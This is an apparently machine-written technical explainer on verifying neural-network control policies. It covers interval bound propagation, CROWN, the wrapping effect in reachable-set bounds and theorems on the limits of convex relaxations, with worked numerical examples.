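# Loose verification bounds and the training of policies that cheap verifiers can prove safe

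## Learned policies, reachable sets and relaxed verifiers

A neural-network policy, or controller, maps the state of a system (such as a drone's position and velocity), or an observation of that state, to an action. A trained policy that does well in tests can still fail from some rare starting condition, and testing alone cannot rule this out (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). Formal verification uses the network's weights and a mathematical model of the system to attempt to prove that no starting condition in a stated range leads to failure.

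Fast verifiers try to prove a policy safe by computing a region that contains every state the system could reach. This region usually also includes states the system can't reach. If any of those overlap an obstacle, the proof fails, even when the system would never have touched the obstacle. One remedy is to spend more computation to get a smaller region. Another is to train the policy so that the fast calculation already produces a small one. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) reports that such training is common for image classifiers but rarer for control policies.

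### The closed loop and its specification

Write x(t) for the state at step t, π for the policy, and f for the model of the system, meaning the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Policy and system together form the closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

In one of their experiments, Chaudhury and colleagues use a unicycle, a simple vehicle model whose state is a position and a heading. At each step, the policy chooses a forward speed and a turning rate, and the model then moves the vehicle along its heading and turns it. The resulting state is the input to the next step. The vehicle starts near (0, 1) and must reach a goal region around (7, 7) while avoiding obstacles centred on (2, 4) and (8, 2). This kind of requirement is called a reach-avoid specification.

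"Near" means inside the initial set, which contains every state in which the system might start. Here, that set is a box that extends 0.1 to either side of the nominal start in every dimension. The policy meets the specification only if it does so from every point in the box.

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in at step t, starting anywhere in the initial set. R(0) is the initial set, and R(t+1) contains every state the loop can reach from R(t) in one step. The vehicle is safe if no R(t) touches an obstacle, and it reaches the goal if R(T) lies inside the goal, where T is the last step. Checking each decision separately is not enough because, as Marzari and colleagues note, a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state as small errors add up.

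### Samples, outer bounds and verdicts

One way to learn about R(t) is to simulate the loop from, say, a thousand starting points and plot the trajectories. A collision in the plot proves that the system is unsafe. If there are none, the system may still be unsafe, because the samples cover only part of the reachable set and a dangerous starting point may lie between two of them.

Deliberately searching for failures, known as falsification, is better than sampling at random, but it can still miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives an example from image classification. A gradient-based attack on a picture of an eight, with 200 iterations and 10 random restarts, found no perturbation that changed the network's answer. Exhaustive search then found one, within the same size limit, that the network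 classified as a two. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) notes that falsification is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

An outer bound is a computed set, often a box, that always contains the reachable set R(t). If the bound misses the obstacle, so does every state inside it, including those reached from starts nobody sampled. To get a bound for each step, the verifier pushes the initial set through one step of the loop, encloses the result in a box, and pushes that box through the next step. Every box contains the true reachable set because each step begins from a set that already covers the true one. Any excess also carries forward, and *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes it as compounding over time. The proof is about the model f, so it applies to a real machine only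 as far as f describes that machine accurately.

The verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. It proves the property if the outer bounds avoid every obstacle and end inside the goal. It reports a violation if it finds a concrete starting state whose trajectory breaks the specification. Otherwise the verdict is unknown, which can mean that the policy is safe but the bounds are loose, or that the policy is unsafe but the search missed the bad trajectory.

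A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe policy safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. A relaxed verifier is sound and fast because it replaces the network with simpler bounds, but it may return "unknown" for a safe policy. Many tools combine relaxed and complete verification. The widely used α,β-CROWN typically starts with a gradient search for a counterexample, then makes one quick pass of relaxed bounds (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). It turns to branch-and-bound only if both are inconclusive, splitting the undecided problem into smaller cases and bounding each again. This stage is complete, but it still returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

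### The cost of an exact answer

Most networks in this field alternate affine layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a vector b, with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero if its input is negative (inactive) and otherwise passes the input on unchanged (active). Exact verification is hard because these states can combine in so many ways.

The reachability problem is to decide whether any permitted input to a ReLU network produces a forbidden output, where linear inequalities describe both. If we know which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a linear function and the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Otherwise, there are 2ⁿ possible activation patterns for n ReLUs. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed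 pattern is quick to check, but every known algorithm for the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues had already claimed NP-completeness in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact solver, but both halves of their proof had flaws. Sälzer and Lange repaired them and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output.

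Verification is harder when the policy runs in a closed loop. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a fixed ReLU network that takes its own output as its next input. A closed loop has this form whenever a ReLU network can express the policy and dynamics together. Even with four neurons per layer, deciding whether the loop can enter a given region within T steps is NP-complete, provided the length of the problem statement grows in proportion to T. If T is written in binary, a short problem statement can specify a huge number of steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, so it provably can't be solved in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

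These are worst cases, which the proofs construct from logical formulas and Turing machines. A trained policy may be much easier to verify, but early exact verification was still slow in practice. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) reported that Reluplex could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 neurons. Their relaxed method, CROWN, gave a guaranteed but inexact answer for networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

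### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest relaxed verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It carries one lower and one upper limit per neuron from layer to layer. Describe a box by its centre c and its radius r, the half-width in each dimension. Gowal and colleagues give the rule for an affine layer:

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with all its signs made positive. For a ReLU, which never decreases as its input grows, it is enough to apply the function to the two limits. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

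A small policy shows the rule at work. It has two state variables, x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, so c = (1, 0) and r = (1, 1). Two hidden neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

and after the ReLU they output h₁ and h₂. The action is y = h₁ − h₂. The affine rule gives both z₁ and z₂ centre 1 and radius 2, hence the interval from −1 to 3. The ReLU turns this into 0 to 3. The output layer is affine as well, and the same rule gives y the centre 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and the radius 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. IBP therefore bounds the action between −3 and 3.

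The true range is −2 to 2. An action of 3 would require h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0 at once, but z₁ reaches 3 only at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where z₂ equals 1. The interval for each hidden neuron was exact. The error arose when IBP combined the two intervals as if the neurons could vary independently.

### CROWN

CROWN tracks how the neurons depend on the input. It computes two linear functions of the input instead of a pair of numbers. One function lies below the network's output everywhere in the box, and the other lies above it.

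The procedure first needs limits l and u on the input z of every ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is certainly active and equals z. If u is at most 0, it is certainly inactive and equals 0. Neither case needs any approximation. Only a neuron whose sign is undecided, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation, and for it CROWN traps the ReLU output h between two straight lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

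The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is sound. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

CROWN then works backward from the output one layer at a time, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line. To get an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons with a positive coefficient and the lower line for those with a negative coefficient. The result is a linear function of the input variables, and its maximum over a box has a closed-form solution.

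In the example both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 3, so the upper line is 0.75(z + 1) and the area rule picks α = 1. The upper bound on the action is

y = h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.75(z₁ + 1) − z₂ = −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.75

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 2.5. By symmetry, the lower bound is −2.5. Most of x₁ cancels between the two neurons, but IBP cannot account for this.

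The choice of lower slope affects the bound. With α = 0 the same calculation gives 3, no better than IBP, and with α = 0.75 it gives 2.25, better than the area rule. The area rule is therefore a heuristic, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. It still works fairly well in practice: on two large image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues used it to certify perturbations 19 to 26 per cent larger than those certified by Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

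In a deeper network, the limits l and u must also be computed for the later layers. The tightest of the simple options is to run the whole backward procedure for each hidden neuron in turn. For m layers of n neurons, the running time then grows as m²n³, which is far more than for IBP but still polynomial. The method also extends to the dynamics. Li and colleagues give linear bounds for sines and for products of two variables, so CROWN can bound a full step of a loop like the unicycle's.

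Other relaxed verifiers use shapes such as zonotopes and Taylor models. A zonotope is a centre plus a list of directions along which a point may move by a limited amount. *From Points to Sets* (2026) explains that an affine layer maps a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope, while a curved activation forces an approximation. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. *POLAR* (2021) applies Taylor models to control loops.

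Conservatism, or looseness, is the excess of an outer bound over the true reachable set. Tightness measures this as the size of the smallest box around the true set divided by the size of the computed box, so 1 is exact and values near 0 are useless. In the example, the true range has width 4, so the tightness of IBP is 4/6, or 0.67, and that of CROWN with the area rule is 4/5, or 0.8. Bound size is the absolute width or volume of the outer bound. Halving the output weights of the little policy shrinks the IBP bound from width 6 to width 3, but it also halves the true range, so the tightness is still 0.67. A small bound can therefore come from a tight calculation or from a system that doesn't move much.

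### Why the verifier has to be cheap

A slow verifier might be acceptable if it ran only once, after training. But a designer who trains first and verifies later risks repeated cycles of training, failed certification and retraining, which *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes as inefficient. The alternative is certified training, in which the optimiser minimises a loss computed from the verifier's bounds. The loss may include a bound-size penalty, which grows with the size of the outer bound.

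That puts the verifier inside the training loop. Chaudhury and colleagues trained their unicycle policy for 20,000 iterations and bounded a 24-step trajectory in each, which comes to roughly 480,000 calls to CROWN for one small policy. At a minute per call, computing the bounds alone would take eleven months. Training also requires the gradient of the bounds with respect to the policy's weights. Standard software can differentiate IBP and CROWN because they consist of matrix products and simple formulas, but a verifier that returns only "proved" or "unknown" provides no useful gradient.

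The second use is at run time. A design-stage proof covers the obstacles and goals the designer knew about, and Chaudhury and colleagues stress that these may change during operation. If an obstacle moves and the policy does not respond to it, the old outer bounds remain valid and the system only has to check them against the new position. But if they now overlap the obstacle, or if a new goal changes what the policy does, the system needs new bounds from its current state before it acts. Shen and Chou go further and build this calculation into the planner, which computes an outer bound for each of the many candidate action sequences the robot compares at each replanning step.

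## How loose bounds stop the proof of a safe policy

### A loose bound on one action

Take a policy with a single state variable x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose the action y is safe when it is below 1.5. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and y = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, both neurons are active and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is 0 to 1, so the policy is safe.

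IBP bounds the two terms separately, giving exact intervals of [0, 2] for ReLU(x + 1) and [0, 1] for ReLU(x). It then subtracts the second interval from the first by the standard rule of interval arithmetic, [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c] (Moore, 1968, *Practical aspects of interval computation*), which gives [−1, 2]. No state gives y = 2, because x would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 or less in the second. But the upper bound of 2 is above the limit of 1.5, so the verdict is "unknown".

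For CROWN, the first neuron is certainly active, because x + 1 is never negative, and only the second needs the relaxation from the previous section: αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1). Subtracting this from x + 1 leaves

0.5(x + 1) ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x

The lower bound is never below 0. The upper bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2 − α, with α the lower slope. With α = 0, CROWN bounds the action between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the policy safe. With α = 1, it gives the exact bounds, 0 and 1. Any α above 0.5 is enough for the proof, and the area rule happens to pick 1.

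Whether the proof succeeds depends on the network's weights as well as the verifier. On this range of x, the network y = 1 − ReLU(−x) computes the same function as the earlier network, so it chooses the same action in every permitted state. IBP can prove this network safe, though not the earlier one. It bounds ReLU(−x) between 0 and 1, so y also lies between 0 and 1.

### A loose bound that grows with time

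Now take a system with two state variables and a policy that turns the state by 45° around the origin at each step and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8. The closed loop is

x₁(t+1) = 0.566x₁(t) − 0.566x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.566x₁(t) + 0.566x₂(t)

where 0.566 is 0.8 times the cosine (and the sine) of 45°. There are no ReLUs and the dynamics are linear, so a verifier has nothing to relax. The initial set is a box of half-width 1 around the origin, and the system is safe as long as neither coordinate exceeds 2 in magnitude.

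The policy is safe by a wide margin. Every state moves 20 per cent closer to the origin at each step. The largest coordinate any trajectory reaches is 1.13, when the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.13) at step 1.

A verifier that encloses the set in a new box at every step instead multiplies the half-width by 0.566 + 0.566 = 0.8 × √2 = 1.131, following the IBP rule for an affine layer. For one step, this gives the smallest upright box around the tilted square. But the corners of that box contain states the system can't reach. The next step rotates those corners too, so the verifier needs a larger box to cover them, and the half-width grows by the same factor at every step.

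| Step | 45° turn: true half-width | 45° turn: redrawn box | 15° turn: true half-width | 15° turn: redrawn box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.131 | 1.131 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 1.280 | 0.874 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 0.724 | 1.448 | 0.724 | 0.941 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 1.638 | 0.560 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.463 | 1.854 | 0.401 | 0.903 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 2.097 | 0.262 | 0.885 |

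At step 6 the computed half-width exceeds 2 and the proof fails. The verified horizon, the number of steps for which the verifier has proved safety from the whole initial set, is therefore five. By then the true set has shrunk to about a quarter of its original width, and the box is eight times as wide as the true set, a tightness of 0.125. Switching from IBP to CROWN would not help if CROWN also computed a new box after each step.

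A policy that turns the state by only 15°, with the same shrinkage, has a growth factor of 0.8 × (cos 15° + sin 15°) = 0.980. Its boxes get smaller at every step, so the proof holds at every horizon. Both policies are safe and bring every state closer to the origin at the same rate, but a verifier that redraws boxes can prove only the 15° policy safe.

The factor stays below 1 for any turn of less than about 17°. It also stays below 1 for turns within about 17° of a right angle, because a quarter turn maps an upright box onto another upright box. If the policy keeps its 45° turn, the factor falls below 1 when each step shrinks the state to less than 0.707 of its size.

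The 15° boxes are still loose. Their tightness is 0.30 at step 6 and keeps falling towards zero, because the true set shrinks by 20 per cent per step and the box by only 2 per cent. The proof succeeds anyway because it only requires the boxes to fit inside the safety limit.

### The wrapping effect

The growth of redrawn boxes is called the wrapping effect, and it was known long before neural-network verification. Ramon Moore developed interval analysis in the 1960s so that computers could produce guaranteed bounds on the solutions of mathematical problems, and he ran into the effect when he applied the method to differential equations. IBP applies the same arithmetic to a network.

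*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang, 2026) works through Moore's classic case, a square that rotates without shrinking. If the square starts with a width of 0.1 and a solver draws a new box after each 45° turn, the box is 1.6 wide after one full revolution, although the true square is back where it began. The remedy in this literature is to store the set's orientation between steps. When Zhang covered the rotating square with small boxes to a fixed accuracy, a method that did this needed 85 boxes at every stage of the revolution, while the number kept growing for a method that discarded the orientation.

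Interval bounds can be just as loose for a contracting system. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2023) studies a simple filter in which each new value is 1.8 times the last one, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a nearly constant input. The true values settle near 14, but the interval bounds are 0.1 wide at step 1, 117 wide at step 10 and more than 300,000 wide at step 20. Subtracting an interval adds its width, so the widths grow as if the filter had a plus sign instead of the minus.

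The true system repeatedly multiplies by a matrix A, while the box widths repeatedly multiply by |A|, which is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The spectral radius of a matrix is the factor by which each multiplication scales a typical vector in the long run. The true system converges if the spectral radius of A is below 1, and the boxes diverge if that of |A| is above 1. The spectral radii of A and |A| are 0.95 and 2.21 for Revol's filter, and 0.8 and 1.131 for the 45° policy. Nedialkov and Jackson's *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods* also moves from geometry to eigenvalues, and treats wrapping as a question of the interval method's numerical stability.

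In both wrapping and the one-action example, two effects of the same variable should cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their magnitudes. Over two steps of the 45° policy, the matrices give x₁ an influence on itself of 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, because two 45° turns make a quarter turn. The box calculation gives 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, distinguish loss within a step, when the computed box is larger than it needs to be, from loss across steps, when even the best box at one step doesn't lead to the best box at the next. They work with sequence models, but the mathematics applies to any repeated update. If each step turns the state by θ and scales it by λ, the box's width is multiplied by λ(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which gives the figures above. In their example, a two-dimensional state shrinks by a factor of 0.85 and turns by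 45° at each step while receiving a small input between −ε and ε. The true state never gets further than 4.7ε from the origin, but the IBP box grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step, and after 50 steps its half-width is more than 22,000ε.

Redrawn boxes stay exact across steps if every entry of the update matrix is zero or positive, because nothing can cancel. They also stay exact if the matrix is diagonal, meaning each variable depends only on its own past. If a policy makes the state spiral or oscillate, its update matrix has neither property.

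### Where looseness comes from

**Lost dependence** occurs even when no neuron is undecided. If x in the one-action example is restricted to between 0 and 1, both neurons are certainly active and y is exactly 1. IBP still returns 0 to 2, because it subtracts an interval for x from an interval for x + 1. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, note that even X − X is not zero in ordinary interval arithmetic. Affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, gives exactly zero for X − X.

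In a closed loop, the most damaging looseness comes from losing the dependence between the state and the action. Suppose the next state is x + u, the policy is u = −0.5x, and x lies between −1 and 1. The next state then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds u separately, between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds this interval to the one for x gets −1.5 to 1.5, so a loop that halves the state at each step appears to expand it by half. Everett compared bounding the network and the dynamics separately with bounding them together, using a double integrator (a point mass whose acceleration the policy controls) and a ten-neuron network. The error was the area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1. Separate bounding gave an error of about 655,000, while joint bounding gave 1,590 and took no longer. An error of 1,590 is still large, but most of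 the looseness here came from bounding the two parts separately.

**Undecided neurons.** The relaxation of an undecided ReLU gets looser as its input interval widens. At zero, the upper line is 0.5 too high if the input lies between −1 and 1, but only 0.05 too high if it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the number of undecided neurons depends on the sizes of the initial set and the network, and on the number of steps.

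The exact sets in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* grow more complex in proportion to the number of neurons that loosen a relaxed bound, so these neurons also make the exact calculation require more computation.

**Nonlinear dynamics.** The system model can need relaxing too. The unicycle's does, because its position depends on its speed times the cosine of its heading. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses each nonlinear function of the dynamics between upper and lower bounds. Chaudhury and colleagues trained an affine policy to steer the unicycle. Its sampled trajectories reached the goal and missed both obstacles, but the CROWN bounds overlapped an obstacle. An affine policy has no ReLUs to relax, so the looseness must have come from the vehicle model and the redrawn boxes.

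Affine arithmetic tracks dependence between quantities, but it can still give looser bounds than interval arithmetic. If a quantity lies between 1 and 3, its square lies between 1 and 9, which is the range interval arithmetic gives. Rump and Kashiwagi show that basic affine arithmetic gives −1 to 9, which includes zero, so a later division by the square fails. They fix this by keeping both bounds and using the tighter one.

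Wrapping, which means redrawing a box around the set of reachable states at each step, adds looseness even if every step is tight. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes the same problem for verifiers that work back from a target set to the states that lead there. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) distinguishes between the error from pushing a set through the loop and the error from storing it in a shape that doesn't match the true set.

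A better solver can't remove the shape mismatch. Zhang gives an example in which a line segment bends into an arc of the parabola x₂ = x₁², with x₁ between −1 and 1. Any convex shape that contains the arc must also contain the point (0, 1), midway between its ends. That point is 0.62 away from the arc, measured by the larger coordinate difference. Small boxes can follow the curve, but it takes 213 of them for an accuracy of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

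A larger initial set leaves more neurons undecided and makes every relaxation looser. If the heading varies by 0.1 radians either way, the cosine varies by 0.005, but if it varies by 1 radian, the cosine varies by 0.46, about 90 times as much. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces therefore tightens the bounds. In Everett's comparison, splitting it into 16 pieces reduced the error of the joint method from 1,590 to 34.

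*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves an upper limit on the width of its interval bounds that depends on the initial width, the error of the network verifier and the rate at which the closed loop expands. This expansion can make a bound wide without making it loose. In an example from Moore's 1968 paper, each new value is 1 minus n times the last one, where n is the step number. A starting interval from 0.63 to 0.64 becomes −39.6 to 10.8 after seven steps. Every value in that interval is reachable, so its tightness is 1, and no verifier could shrink it without a change to the system.

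### What "unattainable" means

A claim that a safety proof is unattainable applies only to a particular verifier, computing budget, initial set and horizon. The 45° policy shows how much each of these matters.

The verifier that redraws one box per step proves safety for five steps. If it stored a disc instead, the proof would hold at every horizon. A disc of radius 1.414 covers the initial box, turning leaves it unchanged, and each step shrinks it by a fifth, so its radius never reaches the limit of 2. Xie and Alanwar prove that for a rotating state that also receives a bounded input at each step, discs overestimate the radius of the true set by a factor of at most π/2, however many steps pass. Bounding two steps at once would also work, because two steps make a quarter turn, which causes no wrapping.

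With more computation, the verifier can prove safety using the original boxes. If it splits the initial set into four quarters and bounds each one separately, it proves safety for ten steps. It can extend the proof by comparing the resulting boxes with the initial set. After two steps, all four boxes lie within 0.96 of the origin in each coordinate, so they are inside the initial set. Every later step repeats a case the verifier has already covered, so four small calculations prove safety for all time.

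Moore reports that, for any rational function, splitting the input region into small enough pieces makes the bounds as tight as one likes. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. Halving every dimension once produces 4 pieces for a two-dimensional state and 64 for a six-dimensional one, and a long horizon may need many rounds of halving.

A smaller initial set also lets the proof cover more steps, but the number grows slowly. With a half-width of 0.1 instead of 1, the single redrawn box stays within the limit for 24 steps instead of five, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 19 steps. Xie and Alanwar construct a harder case, a small recurrent network with an input between −ε and ε. The true set shrinks in proportion to ε, but reducing ε only delays the growth of the IBP box, which eventually reaches a width of at least 0.94 however small ε is.

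The theorems in the next section identify several limits that hold for a whole class of verifiers. Even these limits don't show whether the policy is safe.

An "unknown" verdict is therefore evidence of neither danger nor safety. The 45° policy gets one at step 6, even though its true states are then all within 0.27 of the origin in each coordinate. If the safety limit were 1.1 instead of 2, the computed box would cross it at step 1 and the verdict would again be "unknown", but the system would be unsafe because the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.13).

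## What has been proved about the limits of relaxed bounds

Rewriting a network can tighten its bounds. In the previous section, IBP failed on y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) but gave exact bounds for y = 1 − ReLU(−x), which chooses the same actions. But some functions cannot be written as any network for which IBP gives exact bounds, so training cannot always find one.

### Three points that defeat IBP

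Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a network with a single input x. Its output should be positive at every point less than 1 away from 0, and negative at every point less than 1 away from −2 or 2. The function f(x) = 1 − |x| meets this requirement, but IBP cannot fully prove it for any feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. Every network that gets the signs right has an interval on which its output is positive but the IBP bound includes zero.

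The network's output is continuous, negative just left of −1 and positive just right of it, so it is zero at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove by induction over a network's operations (copying, scaling, adding and ReLU) that if a network gives the same output at several inputs, some box strictly inside the region those inputs span has an IBP bound that includes that output. Applied to −1 and 1, this theorem gives an interval strictly between them whose bound includes zero. The result extends to other bounded activation functions that never decrease, but not to functions such as the absolute value.

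A hand calculation shows the size of this effect. A network can compute 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the interval from −a to a, the true minimum is 1 − a, but IBP subtracts both terms at their largest and gets 1 − 2a, so it can prove the output positive only for a below 0.5. A steeper function equals 1 up to a distance of 0.9 from the origin and −1 beyond 1.1, with straight ramps between. If the network builds each ramp separately and clips it at both ends, IBP can prove the output positive for any a below 0.95. Steeper ramps can bring this limit arbitrarily close to 1, but they require larger weights, and the limit never reaches 1.

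Networks with one hidden layer fail much sooner. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating signs, and require a proof of each point's sign only within a distance α of it, with α at most 1. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, IBP cannot prove all the signs for any such network. The threshold is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

The output has to reverse direction between neighbouring points, and each reversal needs a neuron that switches on or off there. Once a ReLU switches on, it stays on for every point further in that direction. In the true output the slopes of these neurons largely cancel, but IBP adds their magnitudes, so its interval widens with every reversal. At one end of the row, the interval is wide enough to include zero. If no IBP proof is required, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points, because a sum of triangular bumps, one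 per point, has the correct sign wherever one is required.

### Why some network always comes close

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) had already proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error δ above zero, some ReLU network both approximates the function to within δ and has tight IBP bounds. On every box in the region, that network's bounds extend past the function's true range on the box by at most δ at either end.

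The two theorems are compatible because one of them allows the bounds an error of δ. The three-point task requires a positive lower bound even on intervals that end just short of 1, where any continuous output is close to zero. Once the true minimum is smaller than δ, an error of δ can make the proof fail. A network with a smaller δ still fails, but closer to 1, as the steeper ramps do. The impossibility theorem therefore does not rule out proofs about a policy that is safe by some margin.

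Baader and colleagues build the network by cutting the function horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and approximating each slice with a small network. Each small network ends by clipping its output to the slice, so IBP adds at most δ/2 of error there. At most four slices contribute error, two at each end of the bound. Each small network adds up bumps, each covering a box of one or more cells on a fine grid. With ten cells along each of six state variables, there are 55⁶, or about 28 billion, possible boxes.

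The theorem provides no training method and no limit on the network's size. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and others that converting arbitrary networks into a form IBP can analyse is NP-hard.

For control, the theorem is also limited because it covers only the policy, not the closed loop. Even with exact bounds on the action, a verifier can fail to preserve how the action depends on the state, as happened for the policy u = −0.5x.

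### What tighter relaxations can express

CROWN keeps one lower line for each undecided ReLU. The triangle relaxation keeps two, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and the same upper line. The resulting triangle is the smallest convex region around a single ReLU, so no convex relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can be tighter.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which continuous piecewise linear functions each relaxation can express exactly. A relaxation expresses a function exactly if some finite ReLU network computes the function and the relaxation, applied to that network, returns the function's true minimum and maximum on every input box. The table shows the results for functions of one input.

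| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| CROWN, fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| All neurons of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

A tighter relaxation can also give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function, so training has more of them to find. A convex function with 11 straight segments has ten kinks, and the ReLU at each kink can face left or right, which gives 1,024 possible one-layer networks. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all of them. CROWN with a lower slope of 0 is exact for only one network of this kind.

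With two inputs, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, its upper bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. For any other network, the proof takes a box around a point on the line x = y, small enough that every neuron either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch at all. On that box, the obvious network can replace the original without loosening the triangle bound, and its bound is still not exact. The exact bounds are easy to calculate directly, because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, so its extremes lie at two corners of the box.

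Multi-neuron relaxations bound groups of neurons jointly. Bounding the ReLU in y + ReLU(x − y) together with both inputs gives the correct maximum of 1. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that these methods have a limit too. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed two hidden neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

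The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), their midpoint. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but a verifier that works layer by layer cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Increasing the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the limit. Even if a verifier can treat any fixed fraction of a network's layers jointly and optimally, say 90 per cent, the error is still unbounded. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting layers that pass their input on unchanged, until the two halves of the example are too far apart for the verifier to treat jointly. Only a relaxation that spans every layer is exact for all networks. The proof fixes the relaxation first and then constructs a network on which it fails,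 so the theorem doesn't predict the error on a network trained to be easy to verify.

Changing the network or splitting the input region can get around the limit. For any network and input region, there is an equivalent network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The proof constructs it by adding a final stage that clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, so this construction requires knowing those values in advance. The practical alternative is to split the input region until, for each piece, the set of values at every layer is convex. In the worst case, branch-and-bound never needs more pieces with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer.

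### The theory of propagation tightness

Few safety proofs need exact bounds, so it helps to know how loose IBP is on a typical network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derived a formula for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices in turn with no ReLUs between them. If the input box has half-width ε in every dimension, the half-widths of the output are

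smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. The only difference is that IBP drops the signs before multiplying the matrices instead of after. Propagation tightness is the first half-width divided by the second, for each output separately.

For a two-layer network, IBP is exact if and only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. Each path runs through one hidden neuron, and its sign is the sign of the product of its two weights. Paths with a zero weight don't count.

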